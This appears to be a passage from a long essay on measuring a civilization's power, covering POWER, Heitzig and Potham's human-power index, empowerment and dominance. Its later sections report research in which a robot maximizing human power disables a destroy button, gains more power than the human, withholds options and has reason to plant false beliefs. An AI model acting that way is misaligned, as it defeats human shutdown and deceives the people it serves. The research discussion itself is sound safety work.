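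In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the other player wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always sum to 1, which is the value of c. If both always show heads, the matcher wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The other player loses every round but also has a POWER of 1, because they could win every round by switching to tails. Their combined POWER is 2. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time at random. Neither player can then raise their chance of winning above one half, so each has a POWER of one half and the total is 1.

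If the matcher plays at random while the opponent still always shows heads, the opponent's POWER falls to 1/2. The matcher's POWER stays at 1 because it depends only on how the opponent plays, so the total is 1.5.

As the players improve, the sum of their individual scores falls from 2 to 1, but their joint score doesn't change. Two players who act as one agent can match for the matcher's goal and mismatch for the other player's, so with equal weights on the two goals they score 1 however they played before.

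Adding individual POWERs gives the wrong total because each player's maximum is calculated with everyone else's choices held fixed. In the game where both always show heads, one maximum requires the coins to agree and the other requires them to differ, yet the sum counts both. Holding others' choices fixed also leaves out gains that require several people to change at once. Suppose that two groups share a goal that scores 0.5 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. While both choose A, neither can do better alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5, although they could score 1 if both switched to B. Averaging the individual POWERs doesn't help, since the average is also 0.5.

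Stavrianos suspects that when all players have the same goal, their POWERs add up to what each could get if everyone cooperated. The two groups stuck at A share a goal and are at an equilibrium but still fall short of this, so the conjecture also needs a condition on the players' strategies.

A reader of the post in which Stavrianos published the theorem thought it made an obvious point seem complicated, since better play by one player naturally leaves less for the others in a game that not everyone can win. Turner replied that he had expected the total to equal the constant however the players played, but that this was false. After rereading the post, the reader realized they had mistaken POWER for something like a player's chances of winning, when it measures how well the player could do if everyone else's play stayed fixed. They then liked the definition somewhat more.

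Another commenter objected that a group's total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this misleading, because shares always add up to the same number and would hide the real opportunities that players give each other by making mistakes. For a civilization, though, the commenter's objection seems justified, because a population of poor chess players has many members who could beat their neighbours but is not more capable as a result.

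The first reader also complained that the definition takes σ as given, when the hard part is finding out what the other players will do. One could assume an equilibrium, but a game can have more than one. It is also an equilibrium for the two groups that share a goal to both choose B, which gives each a POWER of 1 instead of 0.5. Scoring a single group therefore requires predicting behaviour, which the index otherwise doesn't require. Turner had first tried to avoid this prediction by defining power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, as with the saboteur in the table, but decided that this wasn't quite right. He also acknowledged that the definition leaves out the power of committing first. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and one can make the other swerve by convincingly threatening to tear off their own steering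 wheel.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control over its own future, and the method looks for an equilibrium among them. In one simulation, two pendulums joined by a tendon each acted to increase their own empowerment. They cooperated if they were about equally strong, and one came to dominate if they weren't. In another, a flock of 125 agents with the same drive split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Without that drive, such a flock usually settles on a shared heading.

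### Replacing the best policy with a realistic one

The institutional score needs a different change to the formula. Turner and colleagues' repaired definition, which they call suboptimal POWER, can provide it by using the best policy that the agent knows about. A function, pol, takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. Suboptimal POWER is the average, across goals, of the future scores that these policies earn. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which pol always returns an optimal policy.

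The definition doesn't require the policy to come from one mind. For a civilization, pol could return whatever its parliaments, armies and markets would do if they took up the goal. In the simple case of the council, the council orders the best combination for every goal, but the resulting policy includes the second group's disobedience.

The change can reverse rankings. In the world where an agent that learns by trial finds three of the five terminal states, the first move leads to one of two junctions. The first junction leads to two terminal states, both easy to find. The second leads to three, including the two that such an agent never finds. With uniform scores, an agent that understands everything has more POWER at the second junction (3/4 against 2/3). The agent that has learned by trial is better off at the first (2/3 against 1/2), because it knows how to reach only one state from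 the second. Similarly, settlers with no furnaces are better off on good farmland than on a mountain full of ore, though a joint score with full knowledge might favour the mountain.

Under a realistic policy, a new option can also lower the score, which is impossible under an optimal one. Suppose a civilization reliably picks the best of three permanent outcomes, for a score of 3/4. Then a fourth becomes available. Under a random fifth of the goals, people mistake it for the best and pick it, and under the rest they ignore it. The score falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, whereas a perfect chooser's score would have risen to 0.80. Someone worried about the misuse of new technology would want a measure to capture this drop, but the drop depends entirely on the assumed error rate.

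Estimating that rate is difficult. Turner uses the same kind of function for people who face an AI system. It returns their best plan for each goal, which, together with the AI's behaviour, determines the height of the attainable utility landscape. The result depends on how capable the people are. Turner remarks that if humans were themselves far beyond superintelligent, switching on a machine that maximizes paperclips might barely change the landscape. He grants that nobody can work out this function and says that this doesn't matter because he uses it only to clarify concepts, but anyone who wants to put a number on a civilization's power would need to estimate it.

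A civilization's score also depends on who adopts the goal. If every citizen does, the government has little left to do except share information and divide the work. If only the government does, it has to deal with citizens who want other things, and the score will usually be lower. An institutional score that doesn't specify who adopts the goal leaves out much of what it is supposed to measure.

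History gives some evidence about what institutions can do, but only for goals that people have pursued, which leaves out most of the goals an index might average over. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. A joint policy could have got rid of the missiles too, but the existing institutions did not achieve that. A single rate of obedience for all goals, like the council's nine in ten, is therefore too simple.

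The joint score is easier to defend as an upper limit. It separates what physics and technology rule out from what people fail to agree on, and the gap between it and the institutional score, 0.04 in the example, shows how much is lost to poor organization. On its own, the joint score doesn't rise when institutions improve. Two civilizations with the same land and technology have the same joint score even if one is at peace and the other is in a civil war, until the fighting destroys something that nobody can replace.

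### Does a divided civilization have goals?

An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2020) urges readers to take the perspective of humanity as a whole, including the roughly hundred billion people who have already lived and future generations. It concedes that this can feel unnatural, because "humanity is not a coherent agent".

Disagreement can prevent a civilization from having any goal in the sense the formula uses. Suppose three equally large groups rank three futures from best to worst. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. In votes between two futures, two thirds favour X over Y, two thirds favour Y over Z, and two thirds favour Z over X. A goal gives each future a number, and no set of numbers can match these majority preferences, even though each group's own ranking is consistent, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y a higher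 number than Z, and Z a higher number than X.

The joint score still applies when a civilization's members disagree about what they want, because the analyst supplies the goals. For each goal, the formula evaluates what would happen if everyone pursued it. Similarly, it is reasonable to credit a choir with the ability to sing any piece in its repertoire, even if its members can't agree on a programme.

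The comparison overstates how well civilizations can coordinate, though. Singers who disagree can still take a vote and abide by it. For a world at war, one joint policy is for every soldier on every side to lay down their arms tomorrow morning, so peace by tomorrow counts as attainable in the joint score. This policy is hard to distinguish from that of buying the winning lottery ticket, which nobody has the power to follow. The ticket buyer doesn't know which ticket will win, while the soldiers may know exactly what to do but lack any assurance that the other side will do the same.

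One defence is that agreement depends on will, not ability. Someone who could stand up but doesn't want to is still able to stand, and perhaps the soldiers are likewise collectively able to stop fighting. But a single soldier can't choose the other side's intentions, so they constrain him as a physical obstacle would. Whether peace is attainable then depends on whether the agent is the soldier or both armies, and the formula can't settle that because it takes the agent as given.

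People's convictions raise a related problem, because people are part of both the agent and the world that is scored against the goals. One possible goal is that everyone lives by their own beliefs. A joint policy prescribes what people do, so it can make everyone attend the same temple, but it can't make them believers unless the model of the world includes how behaviour changes belief. The analyst can define such a goal only by including beliefs in the state of the world, and disagreement then limits how well the civilization can achieve it.

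### Are AI systems part of the agent?

The choice of agent matters more when AI does some of the work. Turner describes a game in which people decide whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. Suppose that each goal gives the three outcomes independent uniform scores between 0 and 1. With the AI off, people can pick the better of two outcomes, so they score 2/3 on average.

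With the AI on, the score depends on whether the analyst counts the AI as part of the civilization. If so, the joint policy includes the AI's actions, all three outcomes are attainable, and the score rises to 3/4. If the AI is instead treated as part of the environment and always chooses pancakes, only one outcome is attainable and the score falls to 1/2.

| State of the AI | AI as part of the agent | AI as part of the surroundings |
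|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| On, always chooses pancakes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| On, chooses whatever people ask for | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Counting the AI as part of the agent assumes that it would serve any goal people took up, which is what people worried about AI want to check. Counting it as part of the surroundings avoids this assumption, and an obedient AI still raises the score because what it does depends on what people ask for. Heitzig and Potham (2026) take this second approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, with a single "robot" outside the group of humans whose power they measure person by person.

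This treatment requires a description of how the AI would respond to each goal, including goals nobody has yet given it. An analyst who gets that wrong may credit people with control they would lose as soon as they tried to use it. The analyst must also decide how to classify institutions that already run partly on software. If a ministry's staff hand more of its decisions to AI systems, a score that counts the ministry as part of the agent doesn't fall, even if the ministry would no longer change course at the public's request.

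The reason for leaving AI systems out of the agent is that they might not follow the plan, but a rival government might not either. If the analyst moves everyone unreliable into the surroundings, the agent shrinks to one group, and the joint score becomes that group's score when facing the rest. A dictator whom everyone obeys would still keep the full joint score. One reason to keep rival governments in the agent while leaving AI systems out is that governments consist of people, and the index is supposed to measure what people can do. That reason weakens if some AI systems turn out to have goals that matter in their own right, since they would then be members of the civilization too.

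## Building the index from each person's power

A country that falls under a dictator whom everyone obeys keeps its full joint score. To reflect who holds the power, a measure has to score people one at a time and then combine the scores. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed the most developed measure of this kind, and their 2026 paper derives a revised version from axioms. They designed it as an objective for an AI system that would try to increase people's power without knowing or guessing what anyone wants. An analyst could use the same formulas to score a civilization, though neither paper does so for a real population.

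Scoring people separately matters even when nobody intends to take power away. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The manager gains options, but other team members find it harder to organize their own work. Measuring only the manager's power would miss their loss.

### A person's chance of reaching a goal

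In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any state in the set. The person's capability for that goal, C, is 1 if the present state is already in the set and 0 if the goal is out of reach. Otherwise it is

C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the person's discount rate. C is therefore the chance of attaining the goal, reduced for the time it takes. With γ at 0.9, a goal that a person is certain to reach in two years has a C of 0.81.

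Every goal scores 0 for failure and 1 for success, the same range as under range normalization, so success counts equally for all goals. Such goals can't express degrees, so the islander who gives forest 0.4, pasture 0.9 and rock 0.1 would have to use a goal such as "pasture", which treats forest and rock as equal failures.

POWER uses the best policy for each goal, whereas C uses a model of what the person would actually do. In the 2025 version, people partly follow habits, including social norms, and partly choose for themselves, picking better actions more often than worse ones. Their beliefs about how others will behave may be wrong. The calculation averages over the goals everyone else might be pursuing. C is thus a single-person score of the kind Stavrianos defined, but with realistic behavior instead of the best response.

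Heitzig and Potham list six axioms for C. Under one, C depends only on the probabilities of what happens, and under another, a better chance later always means a higher C now. The axioms don't determine the exact formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they made "a pragmatic choice" of the simplest one.

A model of imperfect people can also give the same person several scores. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person has two states, one goal and a single real decision. Their chance of choosing the better action could be about 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. Someone who expects to choose well later has more to gain from choosing well now, so they do, which makes the expectation come true. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming that no state recurs.

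### From chances to bits

A person's individual power combines the capabilities for all their possible goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, or 1 bit for two goals and 2 bits for four. The parameter ζ, which must be greater than 1, sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

Suppose a lone islander makes no mistakes and has the goals "forest", "pasture" and "rock". Starting from forest, with γ at 0.9, the capabilities are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Their squares add up to 2.47, so the islander's individual power is log₂ 2.47, or 1.30 bits. An islander who starts from pasture has 0.86 bits, and one who starts on the rock has 0. POWER ranks the three starting points in the same order, but it gives a dead end 1/2 instead of 0. Individual power also has no upper limit. Going from 100 outcomes to a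 billion raises it from 6.6 bits to 29.9, while POWER with uniform scores rises by only 0.01.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula in steps. They first assume that all goals count alike, that a better chance at any goal increases power, and that a goal with the same chance in two situations does not affect which ranks higher. They also assume that a goal nobody can reach does not affect power. Under these assumptions, power must be a sum over goals of some function of C, possibly rescaled. Unlike this sum, POWER's average falls when the analyst adds a goal on which the civilization scores nothing.

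The next axiom, *reliability preference*, is that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The function must therefore curve upward, so that two half-chances are worth less than one certainty. Another axiom is that reducing all chances by the same proportion never changes which situation ranks higher, so the function must be a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that the power from unrelated choices add up. A person who can pick one of four meals and one of eight books has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for meals and 3 for books.

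Reliability preference is the most debatable of these axioms. The paper defends it by comparing a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, and so has a chance of 1/2 at each of four goals. With ζ at 1 both would have 1 bit, but with ζ at 2 the second has 0 bits, which seems right. But the axiom also applies to someone with an even chance at each of two goals, who has −1 bit. If this person gives up one goal entirely to make sure of the other, their power rises to 0, which is odd for a measure of how wide a range of goals someone can achieve.

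The case for a ζ of exactly 2 rests on symmetry. A person who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, they have 0. If chance picks the outcome, with equal odds, they have (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature having all the power and the person none, and they want it to be as far below 0 as full control is above it, which requires ζ to be 2. Someone who sees no difference between an unavoidable fate and a random one would reject the argument. (With independent, identically distributed scores, POWER gives both people the same score.)

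Dividing the world more finely can raise or lower the result. A person who can choose between two constitutions has 1 bit. If the analyst then distinguishes ten flags for each constitution and counts all twenty combinations as goals, the same person has 4.3 bits if they also choose the flag and −2.3 bits if the flag is random. Some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the measure. One remedy in the 2026 paper is to make every state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. The 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea because the result wouldn't behave well when the model became more detailed.

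As with the institutional score, adding options can harm a person who chooses imperfectly. Suppose someone is about 20 times as likely to pick the right item from a menu as any particular wrong one. A menu of five items gives them 1.8 bits of power and a menu of 19 gives 2.4, but a menu of 100 gives only 1.5 because they so often pick something they didn't want. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot pursuing their objective would offer roughly the number of options that maximizes this value.

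### Comparison with empowerment

The older measure, empowerment, comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) and is defined without reference to goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as a combination of how much an agent can influence its environment and how much of that influence it can perceive. An analyst can narrow the measure to the parts of the future that matter by choosing what the agent's sensors register, as Shah and colleagues do.

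Empowerment and individual power differ for a person choosing between two levers. Each lever produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other lever's outcome otherwise. Empowerment, the most information the choice can carry about the outcome, is 0.53 bits. A person who always pulls the right lever has a 0.9 chance of achieving either goal, so with ζ at 1 their individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never less than empowerment for a single choice like this one, if the person is fully rational, each outcome is a goal and ζ is 1.

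The inequality can fail when people make mistakes. If the person pulls the wrong lever three times in ten, their chance of achieving each goal drops to 0.66 and their power drops to 0.40 bits. Empowerment stays at 0.53 bits because it depends on the levers, not on how well the person uses them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the comparison to longer tasks, using a version of empowerment in which each action can respond to everything that has happened before it.

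### Combining people

Heitzig and Potham combine individual power into the present aggregate power of a population:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

with one term for each person. The number ξ sets the aversion to inequality, and the 2025 paper chooses a value of 1. Each term is then 1 divided by the person's effective number of options. Someone with four options adds 1/4 to the sum and someone with only one adds 1. The sum therefore measures how disempowered people are, and P rises as it falls.

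| Population, with ξ at 1 | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with 1 bit each | 1 | 0 |
| One with 2 bits, one with 0 | 1.25 | −0.32 |
| One with 20 bits, one with 0 | 1.000001 | −0.000001 |
| Three people with 1 bit each | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| One person with 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | no upper limit |

The score is 0 for two people with 1 bit of power each. If one of them loses that bit, the score falls below 0 and stays there however much power the other gains, because the powerless person's term alone brings the sum to 1 and the other person's term always adds a little more.

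Several axioms lead to this formula. P depends only on how much power each person has, not on who they are. Under the *disempowerment focus*, adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so the terms of very powerful people must shrink towards 0. As with individual power, reducing all capabilities by the same proportion must not reverse a ranking. Adding either of two further axioms to these gives the exponential terms. Under *inequality aversion*, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided that the first still has at least as much afterwards. Under the alternative, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Additivity for a single person gives the logarithm.

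Under inequality aversion, a civilization's power rises when power is spread more evenly across people. Reliability preference works the opposite way within one person's life, where power rises when the person's chances of success are concentrated on fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham present this preference as the dual of the welfare economists' rule about transfers from rich to poor. They also link protecting a person's last bit of power to the idea of minimal individual rights.

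At a ξ of 1, however, that protection holds only against gains to one other person. Take three people with 1 bit each. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two each rise above 2 bits, P goes up. More generally, gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each provably cannot make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a billion others would require a ξ of about 30, and P would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

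Trade-offs at a ξ of 1 are much milder for people with many options. According to the 2025 paper, if someone with k options loses one, two more options for another person with k options are enough to make up for it. If the other person already has 2k options, they would need five more.

Dividing resources equally usually gives the highest P, but not always. Between two people, an equal split is best if power in bits grows in proportion to a person's resources, or more slowly. But if power grows with the square of a person's share, so that half the resources give 0.25 bits and all of them give 1, then giving everything to one person scores higher (−0.58) than an equal split (−0.75). An equal split is best in another example, where each unit of money pays someone to settle one yes-or-no question that a coin toss would otherwise decide. This holds even in a version that gives the most demanding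 goals exponentially more weight.

Like the sum of individual POWERs, this sum can miss what people could do together. For example, two rowers can visit either of two islands, but the boat moves only if they choose the same one. The possible goals are the two islands and staying at home, and each rower expects the other to choose an island at random. Each therefore has a 1/2 chance of attaining any given goal, which gives −0.42 bits if the delay doesn't matter. Acting as one agent, they could attain any of the three goals for certain and would have 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that P could be based on the power of groups as well, but they don't develop the idea.

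### Births and deaths

The model uses a fixed set of people, but that set changes when an analyst compares civilizations of different sizes or follows one for centuries. Heitzig and Potham warn that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings. Neither paper works out how P changes with the number of people, but this is easy to calculate from the formula.

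If N people each have I bits and ξ is 1, then P = I − log₂ N. Doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit unless everyone's effective number of options also doubles. Eight billion people need about 33 bits each to score as well as one person with 0 bits. Adding anyone with less than unlimited power lowers P, even if they have more options than everybody else. This is because the index focuses on disempowerment, so a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged and anyone with less must lower it.

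For the same reason, deaths raise the score if the analyst drops dead people from the sum. When one of two people with 1 bit each dies, P rises from 0 to 1. If everyone dies, the sum falls to 0 and P becomes infinite, so extinction gets the highest possible score.

An analyst can prevent this by keeping the dead in the sum with 0 bits. The same death then lowers P from 0 to −0.58, and a second death lowers it to −1. The 2025 paper similarly gives 0 bits to a person in a permanent coma, because they can attain only the goal of staying alive. But assigning 0 bits to the dead is a choice, since the formula itself calculates a dead person's power from the chance that each of their goals comes true without them. If there are four equally likely outcomes and each is a goal, the result is −2 bits.

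The analyst also has to decide which dead people to include. If the roughly hundred billion people who have died all count with 0 bits, the eight billion now alive can change P by at most 0.11. It makes more sense to include everyone alive at a chosen date and keep them on the list after they die. People born later are then either left out or lower the score by existing. Listing possible people in advance, also with 0 bits, has the opposite effect. A birth then raises the score if the child has any power, which would give the analyst a reason to favor creating everyone on the list.

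Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the effect of population size, so a million people with 1 bit each would score the same as two such people. But it would violate the disempowerment focus, since adding a very powerful person would improve the average. Removing the weakest people would also improve it. For example, one person with 2 bits and one with 0 would score 0.68, but if the powerless person died, the score would rise to 2.

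### Over time and under uncertainty

The last two steps combine P across time and across the different ways the future could go:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Here Pₜ is the aggregate power t steps ahead, and γ belongs to the robot or the analyst rather than to any one person. The parameters η and ρ set how strongly L rewards power that is steady over time and certain. The impatience axiom requires that moving power to an earlier date increase the total, so γ must be below 1. L could also be defined to be indifferent to inequality over time or to reward it. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalize it because they want the robot to smooth out human power, and they penalize uncertainty for a similar reason.

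Anyone using L as an index must therefore choose two kinds of discount rate and the four numbers ζ, ξ, η and ρ. The order in which to combine things is another choice. The authors combine people at each moment and then moments, but they also describe a version that first measures each person's power over a lifetime. (If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and everyone has the same discount rate, the two orders give the same result, because both add up the same terms.)

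L can be far more cautious than individual power. Suppose a person can either choose among 100 certain outcomes or accept a probability p of dying for a choice among a billion. If the person chooses first and faces the danger on the way, each of the billion goals has a capability of 1 − p. With ζ at 2, the gamble gives more individual power unless the chance of survival is below about one in 3,000. Now suppose the same danger comes before the choice, ξ, η and ρ are 1, the dead count as having 0 bits, and all the weight is on the moment of choice. The expected value inside the formula for L is then almost exactly p, compared with 0.01 for the safe option, so the gamble is worse at any risk above 1 percent.

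### Testing the measure as an objective

The 2025 paper gives two ways to calculate these quantities and the robot's policy. In a small world where no state recurs, a computer can work backwards from the final states. In larger worlds, the robot learns in two phases. It first learns how each person would behave if they had each possible goal, without knowing which goal they actually have. It then holds those behaviours fixed while it learns people's chances of success and its own policy together. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure about the second, because people's chances and the robot's policy depend on each other.

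They tested the method in a small gridworld with one human and one robot. A locked door, which the human could not open, stood between the human and a green square. Every open square was a possible goal for the human, and the robot received no reward for helping with any particular one. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The result supports the idea that a robot can be useful without knowing what someone wants. With only one human, the experiment could not test how the formula trades one person's power against another's. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

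The other results are proofs and calculations for simple situations. In one, a human orders one of two tasks but gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot can ask for confirmation before obeying. Each exchange takes time, which is discounted at γ = 0.99. The human's capability for either task is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot would ask once. The 2025 paper gave two as the best number of confirmations because it did not discount the time taken by the final, successful round.

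Predictability also adds to a person's power. Suppose that a robot will do task A or task B depending on which of two buttons a person presses. If the buttons are labeled and no mistakes are made, the person has 1 bit of power. Without labels they can only guess, and with ζ at 2 their power is −1 bit, which is less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did A without asking. The 2026 paper proves that a robot certain to take the best action, facing one fully rational human, can do no better than to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. The human can then plan around that policy. A civilization would likewise gain power from predictable laws and officials.

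In the model, a human can press one button to pause a robot and another to destroy it, and the robot can disable either button. The human can attain more goals with the robot's help than without it, and a working button adds another option. For most settings, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because a pause removes its help only temporarily. In one calculation from 2025, the human can attain 100 goals with the robot active and has a 1 percent chance per step of pressing each button. At these odds, the robot never enables the destroy button. If the chance of pressing it falls to 0.1 percent, the robot enables it only when the human could attain at least 92 goals alone.

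The result depends on treating the ability to destroy the robot as one option among about a hundred. Someone who considers that ability a safeguard for all the others would give it much more weight, but neutrality between goals rules out giving any goal extra weight. The paper mentions that the sum could use weights based on beliefs about what people actually want, which would make the robot more like an ordinary assistant.

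### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham concede several unwelcome consequences, including that a robot that increases human power might acquire even more for itself. In their example, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and a human can read fewer than half of the labels in each box. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the human can't use would delay opening the next box. The human gains power with each box, but less than the robot does.

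The robot might also keep dangerous options from people. The 2025 paper considers a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If the person has about 100 attainable goals and the robot's γ is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. An index based on the formula would likewise give a civilization a higher score for banning almost anything that could leave people permanently helpless, even if they wanted the choice.

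Deception can raise the score too. In another example from 2025, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other doesn't, and P is −3.32 with ζ at 2 and ξ at 1. If each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and P rises to −1.83. A robot that could plant these false beliefs would therefore have a reason to do so.

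The paper suggests penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and how they really behave. To limit people's dependence on it, the robot would plan as though it might break down or turn against them. The paper also calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, partly because a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could make people look more powerful than they are. It leaves unclear whether the side effects are undesirable at all, since each occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. That defence assumes the formula measures power correctly. The formula gives the two mistaken people the higher score whether a robot deceived them or they misjudged each other on their own.

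## Which civilizations the index ranks higher

Some civilizations rank at least as high as others no matter which goals an analyst lists or how the analyst weights them. If one civilization can bring about everything that another can, and just as quickly, it can copy the other's best plan for any goal. It therefore achieves at least as much on every goal, so its average can't be lower under any weighting. Decision theorists call this *dominance*.

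Dominance is less common than it seems. On the island with three states, neither forest nor pasture dominates the other, even though islanders who have trees can still clear them. Forest leads by 0.3 for birds and the two tie for wool, but pasture leads by 0.1 for quarrying, because islanders can reach bare rock a year sooner from pasture. An analyst who gives quarrying more than three times the weight of birds will rank pasture above forest.

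Tarsney (2025) builds a theory of power on dominance in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and each complete plan gives every outcome some probability. One position carries at least as much power as a second if the agent can produce from the first every set of probabilities it could produce from the second. By this standard, survival is at least as good as death for every goal, because a dead agent's future has only one set of probabilities and a living agent could presumably produce the same set by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce power either, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

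A stricter relation holds when one position lets the agent improve on the other in every direction, as having more of a general-purpose resource such as money or energy might. The agent then does strictly better whatever its goal, unless all outcomes satisfy that goal equally, so it would accept at least a small risk to reach the better position. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit either relation, because most of them close off some options.

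### AI systems that make no goal harder

Turner applies the same goal-by-goal comparison to AI systems. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if people can achieve each goal in the set at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off. Calculators meet this condition, but a dictatorial AI that served its builders' original values would fail it for most goals. No AI can meet it for every possible goal, because switching on any AI defeats the goal of never switching one on.

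A critic thought the non-obstruction condition was too strict about small losses. For example, one AI might raise people's score on one of ten goals by 1 and leave the other nine unchanged, while a second AI lowers the score on that goal by 1 and raises the other nine by 10 each. Only the first AI is non-obstructive, although people gain an average of 0.1 per goal from it and 8.9 from the second. The critic at first preferred to maximize a total over all the goals, which would also rank the second AI higher, but later decided that maximizing a total had little to do with letting people correct an AI.

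The critic also questioned the comparison with leaving the AI off. People left to themselves might mistakenly build a machine that turns the world into a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. They would then do very well on that one goal, and a non-obstructive AI would have to preserve the result. It couldn't steer people towards something far better by most other goals, or even warn them, if doing so made the hairstyle utopia slightly less complete. Turner agreed this was a problem and suggested a tolerance, such as requiring the AI to leave people able to attain at least 98 percent of what they could without it. Spending a few thousand years in thought before acting would probably reduce what they could attain by less than 2 percent, so the looser condition allows it.

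Turner didn't accept that people's abilities are so lopsided by default. He expected people who tried their hardest could find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. The critic answered that people can try their hardest and still fail catastrophically. Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction to explain why people want AI systems they can correct, not how to build them. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which aren't a method for reaching the moon.

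Comparing civilizations goal by goal leaves many pairs unranked, as Foster's cautious ranking of menus does, because doing better on one goal can't make up for doing worse on another, as it can in an average.

### Five civilizations and six outcomes

A small model with six permanent outcomes, one of them extinction, shows where the trades matter. A civilization reaches an outcome in one step. The Earthbound civilization can choose among three of the five outcomes other than extinction, and an advanced one can choose among all six. A second advanced civilization has the same choice but a 20 percent chance of going extinct by accident on the way. The table gives their joint scores, first with all six outcomes scored independently and uniformly at random, and then with extinction's score fixed at 0 for every goal.

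| Civilization | Random goals | Extinction always scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 0.50 | 0 |
| Locked into one other outcome | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Earthbound, three outcomes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Advanced, all six outcomes | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Advanced, 20% risk of accident | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The risky civilization ranks above the Earthbound one in the first column and below it in the second. With random goals, an accident replaces an outcome worth 0.86 on average with one worth 0.50, so a 20 percent chance of an accident lowers the average by 0.07. The three extra outcomes raise it by 0.11, which more than offsets the risk. When extinction scores 0, the same chance of an accident lowers the average by 0.17. The extra outcomes raise it by only 0.08, because choosing extinction no longer helps with any goal. The accident risk at which the two civilizations tie falls from 30 percent to 10 percent.

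Dominance settles six of the ten pairs of civilizations if the locked-in civilization's outcome is one of the Earthbound civilization's three. For every goal, the safe advanced civilization is at least as good as each of the other four, the Earthbound one is at least as good as the locked-in one, and the risky one is at least as good as the extinct one.

Tarsney also considers a looser relation that allows relabelling, as Turner and colleagues' theorem does. This settles three more pairs for any goal distribution that treats all outcomes alike. The extinct and locked-in civilizations tie, since each has a single certain outcome. The Earthbound civilization is at least as powerful as the extinct one. The risky civilization is at least as powerful as the locked-in one, because it too can make one outcome certain, by going extinct.

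That leaves only the Earthbound and the risky civilizations, the pair that changed places in the table. Relabelling the outcomes can't settle their order, because the Earthbound civilization has three certain outcomes and the risky one has a chance at six. If goals are hard to satisfy, so that one outcome scores 1 and the rest 0, the risky civilization leads by 0.83 to 0.50. If goals are easy to satisfy, so that one outcome scores 0 and the rest 1, the Earthbound civilization can always avoid the bad outcome and leads by 1 to 0.97. Neither distribution of goals favours any outcome over another.

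Tarsney proves that this problem is general. Suppose there are six possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If five of the six outcomes would satisfy the agent's goal, its chance of success is 1 in the first position and 0.875 in the second. If only one outcome would, the chances are 0.20 and 0.375. So no ranking of all positions can guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two.

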